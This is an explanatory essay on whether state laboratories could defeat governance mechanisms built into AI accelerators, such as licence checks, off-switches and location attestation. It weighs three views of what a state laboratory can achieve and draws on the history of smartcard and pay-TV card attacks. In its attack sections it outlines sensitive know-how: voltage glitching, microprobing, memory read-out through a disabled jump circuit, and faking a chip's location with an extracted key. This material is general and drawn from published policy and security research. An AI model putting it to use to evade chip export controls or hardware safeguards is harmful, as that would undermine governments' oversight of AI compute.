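# Invasive physical attacks on secure chips by state laboratories, and what they mean for governed AI accelerators

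## How a governed AI chip is built and what an attacker wants from it

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic behind large AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Leading developers need these chips in very large numbers and only a few companies can supply them, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) treats them as a natural place to apply rules about AI. For instance, a chip might run only while it holds a valid licence, or report which country it is in. Governance logic is the part of the chip that enforces such rules or makes such reports. It consists of circuits and firmware, the low-level code that starts and manages a chip.

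The party bound by the rules usually has the chip in its own building. If that party is a state, it may also have a state laboratory (one that a government runs or funds) with professional chip-analysis tools, trained staff and plenty of time. Such a laboratory can open the chip's package, touch needles to the wires inside, cut and rejoin circuits, or photograph the whole design layer by layer. How much this would help the state depends on how the chip is built and what exactly the state needs to get out of it.

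### From the transistor to the package

Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, is a convenient example because its basic figures are public. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100* lists the die (the bare piece of silicon inside the package) at 814 mm², roughly a square 3 cm on a side, with 80 billion transistors. Nvidia gives the count as "over 80 billion".

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, allows or blocks a current through the silicon next to it. The H100 uses a design called a FinFET, in which that silicon is a thin upright fin. The gate wraps around three sides of the fin, which gives it better control of the current. A few transistors make a logic gate, such as one whose output is 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and six make a memory cell that holds one bit while the power is on. The H100's 80 billion transistors all lie in a very thin layer at one face of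 the die.

The wiring sits on top of the transistors. A chip of this class has more than a dozen layers of metal, separated by insulator and joined by small vertical plugs. The lowest wires are the finest and connect neighbouring transistors. Higher wires are wider and carry signals across the die, and the thickest ones near the top mostly distribute power. The face with the wiring is called the front side, and the opposite face, the back side, is plain silicon several hundred micrometres thick. An attacker who comes in from the front has to get past the upper wires to reach the wires of interest underneath. From the back, only the thick silicon is in the way.

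Which face an attacker meets first depends on the mounting. Many older and simpler chips sit with the wiring up, and fine metal threads run from the edge of the die to the package. A large processor needs far more connections than fit around its edge, so manufacturers mount it upside down, as a flip-chip, with its wiring pressed onto a dense grid of tiny solder bumps. The back side then faces up, towards the cooler. Someone who takes the cooler off an accelerator finds bare silicon, while the wires are underneath, against the package. (Whether a laboratory can go further and still have a working chip is a separate problem.)

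The H100 die also shares its package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which ZDNet's *Nvidia unwraps Ampere successor Hopper and 80 billion transistor H100 GPU* identifies as HBM3. Each stack is a pile of thin memory dies with vertical connections running through them. The processor and the stacks sit side by side on a shared wiring layer, the interposer, which sits on the package base. Engineers call this side-by-side arrangement a 2.5D package. Data passing between the processor and memory never crosses the circuit board, where an attacker could tap it with ordinary equipment. To lift the processor off and reach its front side, an attacker has to break thousands of tiny joints.

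The names of process nodes, or generations of manufacturing technology, mislead almost everybody at first. TechPowerUp lists the H100 as a 5 nm chip but gives its process as "4N". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Hopper H100 GPU With 80 Billion Transistors* explains that 4N is a version that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC tuned for Nvidia, and that it is different from TSMC's generic N4. Both numbers are labels rather than measurements, left over from a time when a generation's name roughly tracked the length of a transistor's gate. Dividing the die's area by its number of transistors gives a better sense of the scale at which a needle or an ion beam has to work. Each transistor has about 10,000 square nanometres, equivalent to a square some 100 nm on a side, and the finest wires in a 5 nm-class process repeat about every 30 nm.

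### The root of trust

A small portion of the chip's 80 billion transistors forms the root of trust, which holds the chip's keys and checks its firmware. The rest of the chip's security depends on it. Phones have had the same thing for years. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, which lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on the device.

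The mechanism relies on digital signatures. The manufacturer keeps a private key for signing firmware and gives out a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to forge one. At the factory, it writes the public key, or a short digest of it, into the chip's fuses, which are memory cells that can be written only once. When the chip powers on, it first runs a short program that is physically part of the die, so no update can alter it. This program loads the next piece of firmware, checks its signature against the fused key, and hands over control only if the check succeeds. That piece can check the next in the same way. This procedure is called secure boot. Petrie and Aarne describe a companion to it, rollback protection, in which the chip also compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory. Without it, an attacker could load an old release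 that has a valid signature but a known vulnerability.

Secure boot keeps unauthorized code from running, but it gives a remote computer no evidence about the chip. Attestation provides that evidence, and it requires the chip to have its own private key. The remote computer sends a random number as a challenge, and the chip signs it, often together with a digest of the firmware it is running. The signature shows which chip answered and, if the digest is included, which firmware it was running.

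The root of trust contains two kinds of key. The manufacturer's public key is not secret, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it and would have to replace it or disable the circuit that uses it. The chip's own private key must stay secret, because an attacker with a copy can impersonate the chip. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, whose publishers include a vendor of location checks, describes this private key as "unextractable". Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* assumes instead that an adversary who has the chip may well be able to extract it. Much of the dispute over state laboratories is about whether they can extract this key.

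### What governance logic would do

Licensing is perhaps the simplest proposal. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware for existing accelerators that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator and stops the chip when none arrives. The manufacturer would have to help, because secure boot rejects any firmware the manufacturer has not signed.

An off-switch could work through the same channel, either as a licence that the regulator declines to renew or as a direct command to shut down. An attacker can block the command by unplugging the network cable, but the licence will still expire. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), mentions a further possibility, that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips found in forbidden places.

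That requires knowing where the chips are. The favoured method is for a server at a known location, called a landmark, to send the chip a challenge and time the signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives 2 milliseconds after the challenge was sent puts the chip within 300 km of the server. Real networks are slower than light, so the true distance is shorter. A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer.

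The guarantee holds only as long as the key stays in the chip. Anyone with a copy of the key can use a cheap computer next to the landmark to answer for an accelerator on another continent. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead of by a key, and in small-scale tests their method recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy. That is promising, but such tests are weak evidence that the method could tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners are trying to cheat.

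Other proposals go beyond licences and location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers limiting how many accelerators an owner can connect to one another, which would restrict the size of the models they could train. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious scheme, which would put a separate guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world. This processor could check all data and instructions going in and out against a set of rules, and block the chip if they broke those rules. It could also require a firmware update about every three months and stop the chip if the owner skipped one.

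An enclosure would surround both processors. If it detected an intrusion, it would wipe the keys. Designers could also have it blow many tiny fuses to ruin the AI chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues want the design to withstand state-level adversaries. They are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

How strong the enclosure has to be depends on what it is for. Petrie and Aarne argue that if the purpose is to verify what chips have been doing, it is enough that tampering leaves traces, because a state that wants to cheat in secret cannot let an inspector find a large number of damaged enclosures. A promise about future use is harder to secure, because traces would not deter a state that has decided to break the agreement openly. Only an enclosure that destroys the chip before the attacker gets through would stop it.

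The guarantee processor's signals are much harder to interfere with if it is on the same die as the accelerator, because they never leave the silicon. A processor added to existing hardware could be available sooner, but an attacker could more easily separate it from the chip it is supposed to monitor.

### What exists in December 2026

The guarantee processor is still a proposal. Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that a version inside the accelerator would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI work, counting from when a manufacturer seriously began work on it. Today's accelerators have more limited security features, known as confidential computing, which are built for cloud customers. They encrypt a customer's data and attest to the chip's state, so that a company can rent a chip without having to trust the cloud operator. These features are a useful foundation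 because they already include a root of trust, but they are designed to protect against a cloud operator rather than a government laboratory that can destroy many chips while developing an attack.

Most of what location checks need already exists. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, James Petrie, a proponent of the guarantee processor, said that Nvidia's processors contain the necessary key, according to the company's documentation. Nvidia also has software that uses network delays to estimate a chip's location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* described it as an agent that customers install themselves, and reported that it would come first to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, because Blackwell has stronger attestation.

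On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far. The requirement applies to customers, and nothing in the announcement suggests that a chip would stop working without the tool. A smuggler would presumably just not install it, and so would not need a laboratory attack to avoid it.

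The US may soon require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips that go abroad. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would have the Commerce Department impose this requirement. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has not yet passed the package.

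The Chip Security Act would require less than its name suggests. In the version that a House committee approved in March, a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or just a periodic on-site audit (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would have a year to impose the requirement. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for it, cites a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring mechanisms "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

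It now seems fairly clear that chip makers could comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the opposite, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. It is less clear how much the checks would achieve. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that timed messages backed by physical inspections would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that the method's considerable shortcomings have received too little attention.

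China has summoned Nvidia over suspected hidden controls in its chips. In the summer of 2025, the country's cyber regulator alleged that the chips could track their location and shut down remotely, in a statement reproduced in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia says publicly that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. A government that doubts this has a reason to look inside the chips whether or not anyone builds governance logic into them.

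### Kinds of attack and what they are for

Security engineers sort physical attacks by how far they intrude. A non-invasive attack leaves the package closed. The standard example, which Petrie and Aarne use, is a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply just as the chip checks a firmware signature. On an unprotected chip, this can make a failed check count as a pass. Once someone has worked out such an attack, others can often repeat it cheaply on many chips.

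A semi-invasive attack opens the package but leaves the circuits intact, for example to observe them with light. An invasive attack opens the package and makes contact with, cuts or removes parts of the chip. It needs the most expensive tools and often destroys the chip. Petrie and Aarne want their design to be secure against non-invasive attacks, but ask only for "resistance" to invasive ones.

The attacker's goal matters at least as much as the method. One aim is to read a secret, typically the private key a chip uses to identify itself. With that key, the attacker could fake location reports or attestations without altering the chip's circuits.

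Reading secrets from the chip does not help an attacker get past a check that relies on a public key, such as a check for a licence that only the regulator can sign, because the chip doesn't hold the signing key. The attacker has to change the circuit instead, so that the check always succeeds or its result no longer reaches the part that could stop the chip.

The remaining aim is to copy the design by recovering the netlist, the full list of logic gates and the connections between them. A netlist can help with the other two aims, since it is hard to find the right wire to cut among billions without one. A state might also want it in order to manufacture the chip without the governance logic. Commercial firms already do a limited version of this work. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Hopper H100 Tensor Core GPU TSMC Custom NVIDIA 4N FinFET Process* is an analysis of the H100's floorplan that anyone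 can buy, but a floorplan shows only what each region of the die does, which is far less detail than a netlist contains.

Any of these aims can lead to a class break, an attack on one chip whose result defeats every chip of that kind. Suppose a manufacturer puts the same secret licensing key into every accelerator of one model, and a laboratory reads it out of a single chip after a year's work and a hundred ruined samples. The laboratory can then write valid licences for every accelerator of that model in the country without opening another chip.

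If each chip has its own key, or if the attacker has to cut a wire in every chip, the attacker must repeat the work on each one. The total cost then grows with the number of chips, and it grows faster if the designers have spread thousands of redundant security blocks across the die.

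## Three views of what a state laboratory can achieve

Most people who write about governed chips accept that a state could break into a single accelerator with enough effort, but they disagree about what it would gain. The any-chip view is that a state can defeat any chip it holds, so governance logic cannot bind it. The fleet view is that breaking one chip unlocks only that chip and leaves the state's other hundred thousand locked. The foundry view is that a state with advanced chip factories would make chips without governance logic instead of attacking locked ones.

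The same writer's work can support more than one of these views. For example, Petrie and Aarne, who favour putting a guarantee processor in every accelerator, provide some of the best arguments for both the any-chip view and the fleet view.

### A state can defeat any chip it holds

The first argument for the any-chip view is that a designer has to settle a chip's defences before manufacturing begins, and the attacker then has years to study them. The attacker can also buy more samples after ruining the first ones, and needs only one way in. If the laboratory finds a flaw in the silicon itself, the manufacturer cannot repair the chips it has already sold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how rival states could check each other's AI development, calculates that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each might cost $120 billion.

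Petrie and Aarne looked at the strongest protection on sale, enclosures that wipe their keys when sensors detect an intrusion. The US government certifies such devices under a standard called FIPS 140. In April 2025, four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest of its four ratings, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. Researchers did extract keys from an older IBM model, but they attacked its software, not its enclosure. Petrie and Aarne still concluded that nation-states can likely compromise the best current enclosures, though the cost of compromising each additional device is difficult to estimate.

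This judgement deserves some weight because it comes from people who want such hardware to succeed, but they cite no test of a top-rated enclosure by a state. Manufacturers publish little about how their defences work because physical protection, unlike a good cipher, tends to get weaker once attackers know the details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the four devices have survived serious attacks or never faced any. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

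An accelerator is also harder to enclose than a cryptographic device. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without letting a tool in. Petrie and Aarne consider putting a very thin, heat-conducting barrier between the chip and its cooler. They also consider a larger enclosure that lets air or coolant pass, perhaps through a metal-coated foam with no straight path to the inside. Both would need development, and neither resembles what IBM sells.

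Certification also doesn't establish whether a chip can withstand a state laboratory. In *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda drawn up with the help of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that the committee behind FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, did not write it with nation-state attackers explicitly in mind. They add that no commercial red team, a team hired to test a system by attacking it, can fully imitate a well-resourced state. Gekker works for a company that sells red-teaming, so this second claim goes against the company's commercial interest. To find out whether its chip would withstand one state's laboratory, a manufacturer would probably need another state's laboratory to test it.

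A bank that buys a certified device wants it to stay secure. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* emphasises that with governance logic the user may be the attacker, so the anti-tamper measures may need to be unusually reliable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design that could protect AI models from the most advanced states with existing technology. However, its operating constraints include restricted physical access, which nobody can impose on a state that holds the chips in its own data centre.

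The any-chip view is strongest when the state wants a secret it needs to steal only once. Gekker and colleagues worry mainly about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief who gets the weights out of one device has the whole model, and it hardly matters if the attack cost $50 million and destroyed the hardware.

How well licences and off-switches would constrain a state depends heavily on the cost of defeating each chip's protection, which is unknown. If a state could get through the best enclosure for $500 a chip, these controls would barely constrain it. At $500,000 a chip, the state would do better to buy or smuggle more chips. Petrie and Aarne's judgement is compatible with both figures.

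### What interviewed experts said about on-chip security

Baker and colleagues also interviewed 18 experts in fields ranging from hardware and computer security to international relations. The experts had worked in academia, industry and nonprofits, and Baker and colleagues do not mention any experience in government laboratories. The interviews were not a poll, because the experts were asked either to check the study's findings for errors or to answer narrower technical questions. Most of the remarks below come from one or two people.

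The most pessimistic remark came from a hardware security expert, who said that the security community had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module (a component that only holds keys and performs security functions) it had obtained. Taken literally, the remark is hard to reconcile with the four top-rated devices that nobody has publicly broken, unless the community has never examined them properly.

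Yet the same expert was among six interviewees who thought that dedicated security modules would improve security, because a small part with one job is easier to protect. Leading AI chips do not have such a module, according to Baker and colleagues. In Nvidia's GPUs, a processor that also has other tasks does the security work.

Two academics also complained that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to stress-test their products. Another expert said it was "very difficult" to convince companies that they might have to sacrifice performance for security. Several interviewees said the study's scenarios differed from those they normally work on. Security engineers can usually trust somebody, such as the chip's designer or the cloud provider, but under a treaty between rivals, the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user might all be working together against the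 inspector.

This is decent evidence that current accelerators would not hold up well. It is weaker evidence about what a determined designer could achieve, because most of the complaints are about neglect, and companies can stop neglecting things. Baker and colleagues mention the iPhone as an example. Jailbreaking, which means getting round the phone's secure boot, was common in the early to mid-2010s, whereas publicly known methods now work only on phones whose owners have not updated them for several years. (Publicly known methods are not the ones a state would rely on, of course.)

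Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have unfixable design flaws that a state could exploit to bypass them. They acknowledge that existing mechanisms might still be secure enough.

### How long better protection would take

Gekker and colleagues report estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop tamper resistance against state-level attackers. These estimates may be less encouraging than they sound.

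Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the same range but applies it to on-chip governance mechanisms in general. Ansari credits it to Aarne and colleagues, who wrote the 2024 CNAS report. Both figures quite possibly come from the same estimate. If they do, it is an estimate of how long firms would take to build the mechanisms, not a forecast that chips will withstand state laboratories by 2030.

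The same estimate adds four years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If firms had started when Ansari's paper came out in April 2026, governed chips would be widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. Petrie and Aarne's separate estimate for replacing older chips is broadly similar.

Protection that only shows signs of tampering could come sooner. Petrie and Aarne think adapting existing methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, and they want something ready to deploy within one to three years. They would treat an enclosure that can stop an openly hostile state as a separate project and pursue it only if a promising approach turns up. They also suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge whether such an enclosure is feasible. *Mechanisms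 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is similarly cautious about remote shutdown. It expects manufacturers would have to harden the chips during production, and warns that mechanisms that resist adversaries may be difficult to design.

### Breaking one chip does not free a fleet

Those who hold the fleet view accept nearly everything above but focus on how many chips the state has to break. Petrie and Aarne themselves write that stealing sensitive data might require attacking only one device, whereas getting round licences might mean modifying thousands or even millions.

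*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) defines success as preventing the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so an attacker who unlocks a few dozen has not defeated the system. Even 10,000 is modest by current standards. According to Baker and colleagues, frontier AI development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

Petrie also argues that putting thousands of independent locks on each chip would remove the attacker's usual advantage of having to succeed only once. The attacker would have to get past most of the locks without damaging the circuits that make the chip worth having.

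Ansari gives the most systematic version of the fleet view. Ansari argues that whether a chip is "tamper-proof" depends on who is attacking it, and complains that writers on governance tend to treat it as a yes-or-no property. Ansari therefore sorts attackers into three tiers.

| Tier | Attacker | Realistic attacks | What protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence check | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
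| 2 | Well-funded non-state groups | Voltage glitches, and side-channel attacks that infer a key from a chip's power use or radio emissions | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| 3 | States with failure-analysis laboratories | Circuit editing, microprobing, full reverse engineering, backdoors planted in the supply chain | Ensure that an attack leaves evidence |

Ansari thus accepts that a state can carry out the full range of invasive attacks, but argues that they do not scale. Editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors", according to Ansari, who sees a greater danger from states in backdoors inserted during design, packaging or manufacturing, because these would spread to the whole production run.

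The argument depends mostly on the claim about economics, for which Ansari gives no cost estimate. The claim could easily be wrong for a simple design. One estimate puts a single circuit edit at under $1,000. At that price and one edit per chip, a state could free 10,000 H100s for less than $10 million, while the chips themselves would cost about $300 million. If every chip needed thousands of edits, the work would cost far more than the chip. Whether the fleet view is right may therefore depend on the chip's design.

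Petrie and Aarne are less confident than Ansari that the sheer number of chips protects the fleet. They imagine a state that openly breaks a treaty and assigns thousands of technical experts to the problem. Once the experts had found a hardware weakness, they might set up a systematic process for disabling the governance hardware in one accelerator after another. Whether this is practical would depend on how often the modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes. All of these could improve with practice, and the time per chip might fall from a year for the first to an afternoon for the thousandth.

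The fleet view also relies on detection. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors cannot physically prevent a government from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of noticing. A government that attacked its own chips would likewise risk being detected, through marks on the chips or gaps in a chip register. Baker and colleagues similarly say that secure boot for on-chip verification must be tamper-evident, so that a state cannot secretly disable it, but need not be tamper-proof.

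Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that a system is secure enough if most actors would lose more than they gain by cheating. A secret state programme could employ hundreds of specialists, they write, but it would still have to get past random inspections, foreign intelligence services and packaging that shows damage. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made cheating less worthwhile without perfect verification. The example is awkward because the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for most of the time it was a party to that treaty.

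Detection also requires inspectors to have access to the chips. It is reasonable to assume they will under a treaty with inspections, but not under export controls, where the chips may have been smuggled into a country that would never admit an American inspector. Detection does not help against open defiance either. In those cases the fleet view depends entirely on the cost per chip.

Supporters of the fleet view concede much about what states can do. The main adversary in Petrie's threat model is a secret, non-state project with a budget of $1 billion. A nation-state that openly tries to unlock its chips is the "ambitious" case, partly because it might have helped design or make the chips, or might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. Supporters also accept that a state can get into one chip, so they must accept that it can learn any secret that all the chips share.

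### A state with its own foundry would not need to break chips

A state with a sufficiently advanced chip factory, called a foundry or fab, could recover the design of a governed accelerator, delete the governance logic and manufacture the rest. It could also design its own accelerator without that logic. Either way, its engineers would do the work once per design, and every chip made from that design would lack governance logic. Separate keys for each chip, redundant locks and tamper alarms would be irrelevant, because nobody would be attacking a governed chip, except perhaps to copy it.

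This view seems to have no dedicated advocate and appears mostly as a caveat in the work of people who favour hardware governance. Ansari, who states it most fully, argues that hardware governance depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. As of 2023, TSMC dominated production below 7 nm, and Samsung and Intel were the only other producers. Ansari writes that a governance scheme that makes no allowance for this concentration changing is "building on a foundation it cannot control".

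Baker and colleagues make a related point about treaties. Even if every known AI chip had a lock that blocked forbidden work, an inspector would still have to find the world's chip factories, and perhaps the older computing clusters too, before relying on those locks, because chips from an undeclared factory might not have one. The inspector would need satellite images and other, less technical methods for this search.

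Neither source concludes that tamper resistance is pointless. Ansari concludes that it is urgent, because the mechanisms have to be in place before the period of concentrated manufacturing ends. Development and deployment might take five and a half to eight years. If a rival could make competitive accelerators in five years, the protection would arrive too late to matter for that rival. In Ansari's survey, assessments of China range from chips approaching parity with recent Western designs to self-sufficiency that is years if not decades away.

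Governance logic might even shorten the period. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation. An off-switch that a foreign country controls could plausibly have the same effect. A government that already suspects Nvidia of hiding controls in its chips would have one more reason to pay for domestic chips, even if they were slower.

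Even on the foundry view, tamper resistance matters for as long as the state lacks the factories, which for most countries could be a very long time. It still matters if the state has a foundry that produces too few chips, or chips much worse than the imported ones. A new foundry also doesn't unlock the governed chips a state already owns, so a country with a million of them would still have a reason to send some to the laboratory.

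### The factual questions on which the views part

Much of this disagreement is about matters of fact, and there is published evidence on most of them.

1. Have laboratories broken chips that passed security certification, such as smartcards, pay-television cards and the security chips in PCs? The any-chip view needs a long record of success, preferably including the highest ratings. The fleet view can live with such a record if most of the attacks stayed expensive to repeat.

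2. Who has the equipment and the people? One good laboratory is enough for the any-chip view. The fleet view needs suitable tools and skilled operators to be so scarce that a state could not get through thousands of chips in a useful time.

3. Can an attacker open the package and keep the chip working? For the any-chip view this has to succeed only occasionally, since a state can afford to ruin samples. The fleet view is much safer if the losses are high. The answer makes no difference to the foundry view, because a dead chip photographs as well as a live one.

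4. Can probes read the wires inside, and do shield meshes stop them? The any-chip view needs probing to work on current process nodes, with some way past the mesh, or else another route to the same signals. The fleet view needs each chip to require fresh probing.

5. Can light through the back of the chip read its secrets? The any-chip view needs light to pick out useful signals among very small transistors. A yes would be worse news for the fleet view than successful probing. A laboratory might repeat an optical attack on many chips and leave little for an inspector to find.

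6. Can a laboratory read stored keys, and what does one key unlock? The any-chip view needs only the first part to be true. The fleet view depends on the second, because a key from one chip has to be useless on all the others.

7. Can a laboratory cut out the governance circuit, and on how many chips? One working example would satisfy the any-chip view. The fleet view needs the cost of each edited chip to exceed what the state gains from it, or the edits to leave traces where somebody can inspect them.

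8. Can a laboratory recover the full design from images? Copying a governed chip requires a complete and accurate netlist, whereas a home-grown design does not, so the foundry view survives a no. Even a partial netlist would help the any-chip view by showing where to probe or cut. The fleet view can tolerate a full one, provided that the laboratory still has to treat every chip separately.

9. Could a state's own foundry make the chip without its governance logic? The foundry view needs a yes, in large numbers, at competitive performance, and before governed chips are widespread. The fleet view may be right about tampering whatever the answer, but it is of little practical use unless the answer stays no for most of the next decade.

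## What laboratories have done to certified smartcards, TPMs and pay-television chips

Nobody yet sells an accelerator with strong governance logic, so there is no record of attacks on one. The closest evidence comes from about thirty years of attacks on small chips that hold keys. A smartcard, such as a bank card or phone SIM, is a plastic card with a processor, memory and keys on a single piece of silicon. Pay-television companies give subscribers similar cards that unlock the channels they have paid for. A TPM (trusted platform module) is a comparable chip inside a PC that stores encryption keys and helps check the software that starts the machine.

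Smartcards, TPMs and pay-television chips do roughly the same job as an accelerator's root of trust. Pay-television cards are an especially good comparison because the attacker is often the customer, who has the card at home and wants it to do something the provider forbids.

Small teams have broken many of these chips, including at least a few with high certifications. The damage depended more on what the chip stored than on how hard it was to break.

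### Smartcards in the 1990s

Early smartcards had little physical protection apart from being small. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, uncovered a smartcard's chip and kept it fully working, with $30 of tools from a pharmacy. A smartcard vendor's marketing director said customers weren't asking for anything really sophisticated.

Their most striking result was on a better-protected chip, the Dallas DS5002FP, which payment terminals and pay-television systems used. A European signals security agency had described the chip's product series as the most secure on general sale. The chip kept its program encrypted in external memory and decrypted each instruction as it read it, using a key unique to that chip. One version also had an extra metal layer to keep probes out.

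Markus Kuhn bypassed the metal layer by feeding the chip guesses at encrypted instructions, more than 300 a second, and watching how it reacted. The first search covered 65,536 combinations, which takes under four minutes at that speed. Because the chip encrypted its data one byte at a time, Kuhn then had to try only 256 values to work out the encryption at a given address. After doing this for enough addresses, he could write a short program, encrypted so that the chip would run it, that output everything in the chip's memory. The project took less than three months in a student laboratory and needed about $300 of equipment besides an ordinary PC.

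Pirates were meanwhile attacking the silicon directly. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) explains how pirates read out a card's memory. A processor works through memory addresses in order unless an instruction makes it jump. If an attacker damages the small circuit that handles jumps, the processor steps through the memory from beginning to end. Needles on the wires between memory and processor can then record everything that passes, including keys the card has never used.

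A complete probing workstation cost tens of thousands of dollars, or over $100,000 for a luxurious one, but a patient attacker could build one from second-hand parts for under $10,000. Each invasive attack took hours or weeks and destroyed the card's packaging. It also showed attackers how the card worked, and they often used that knowledge to develop a non-invasive attack that they could repeat on other cards of the same type within seconds. Kömmerling and Kuhn had seen this happen many times in pay-television piracy. The cost of the first invasive attack can therefore be a poor guide to the cost of attacking later cards.

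### The pay-television card wars

A satellite broadcaster sends the same encrypted signal to a whole continent, and every subscriber's card must decrypt it. The cards therefore often contained the same secret, and anyone who extracted it from one card could make and sell counterfeits.

Ross Anderson's textbook chapter, also called *Tamper Resistance* (2020), traces much of the strong demand for counterfeit cards to 1993, when a satellite broadcaster suddenly encrypted "Star Trek", which viewers across Europe had been picking up from British channels for years. Germans had no legal way to buy it, and many engineering students started looking for weaknesses in the cards. In Ireland and Canada, selling forged cards was not yet illegal. From about 1994, according to Kömmerling and Kuhn, attackers reverse-engineered almost every type of processor used in European pay-television cards, and later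 in American and Asian ones.

The broadcasters put several keys and algorithms into each card and switched to new ones over the air whenever counterfeits appeared, until the memory read-out technique exposed the unused keys as well. They also added special cryptographic circuits, which a pirate would have to reconstruct instead of just copying software. Anderson writes that by the late 1990s some pirates were paying commercial reverse-engineering laboratories to do this. In 1995 the chip maker STM introduced the shield mesh, which raised the cost of attacks again.

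The industry came to treat breaks as a normal business expense. According to the legal news service Out-Law, NDS, a News Corp. subsidiary that made card systems, argued that any smartcard can be hacked if it stays in use long enough, and said it had therefore built periodic card replacement into its business plan.

NDS made that argument while defending itself against its French rival Canal+, which sued it in 2002. Canal+ alleged that NDS engineers in Israel had deliberately broken the Canal+ card in 1998 and published its code in 1999 on websites that counterfeiters used. Canal+ put its losses at over $1 billion, and NDS called the suit "outrageous and baseless", according to Next TV's *Canal+ and NDS in Countersuits*. Oliver Kömmerling, who co-wrote the 1999 paper, said he had consulted for NDS since mid-1996 and had helped it set up a research facility in Haifa, according to the Australian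 Financial Review's *Breaking the pay-TV code-breakers* (2002).

No court decided whether the allegation was true. Canal+ dropped the suit after News Corp. and Telecom Italia bought an Italian satellite platform from Canal+'s parent company, according to Next TV's *Canal Plus Drops NDS Suit*.

A similar case did reach a jury. EchoStar, an American satellite broadcaster, sued NDS in 2003, claiming that piracy had forced it to replace 9 million cards for more than $94.6 million, according to the legal blog California Attorney's Fees. Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case* reports that trial testimony confirmed that NDS engineers in Haifa had reverse-engineered satellite-television cards. But the jury rejected EchoStar's main claim, which blamed NDS for an internet posting in December 2000 that allegedly compromised the cards. EchoStar had sought up to $2 billion and won $1,500 in statutory damages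 for what California Attorney's Fees' *Special Fee-Shifting Statutes* calls a technical violation. It later paid NDS $18.9 million to resolve the litigation, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Pays NDS $18.9M To Resolve Hacking Litigation*.

The cases are therefore weak evidence about who leaked what, but good evidence that a medium-sized company could run a laboratory that took apart a rival's security cards. By 2002 this work already needed money and proper equipment. The newspaper Dawn quoted Neil Barrett of the British firm Information Risk Management as saying that hacking a smartcard was "not a garage activity any more".

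EchoStar's replacement bill comes to about $10.50 per card. Broadcasters could survive repeated breaks because the security was in a cheap card they could post to customers without replacing the expensive receiver. An accelerator with its root of trust on the main die has no cheap part to swap, and a hostile state would be unlikely to send its chips back for replacement.

### Tarnovsky's attack on a security chip

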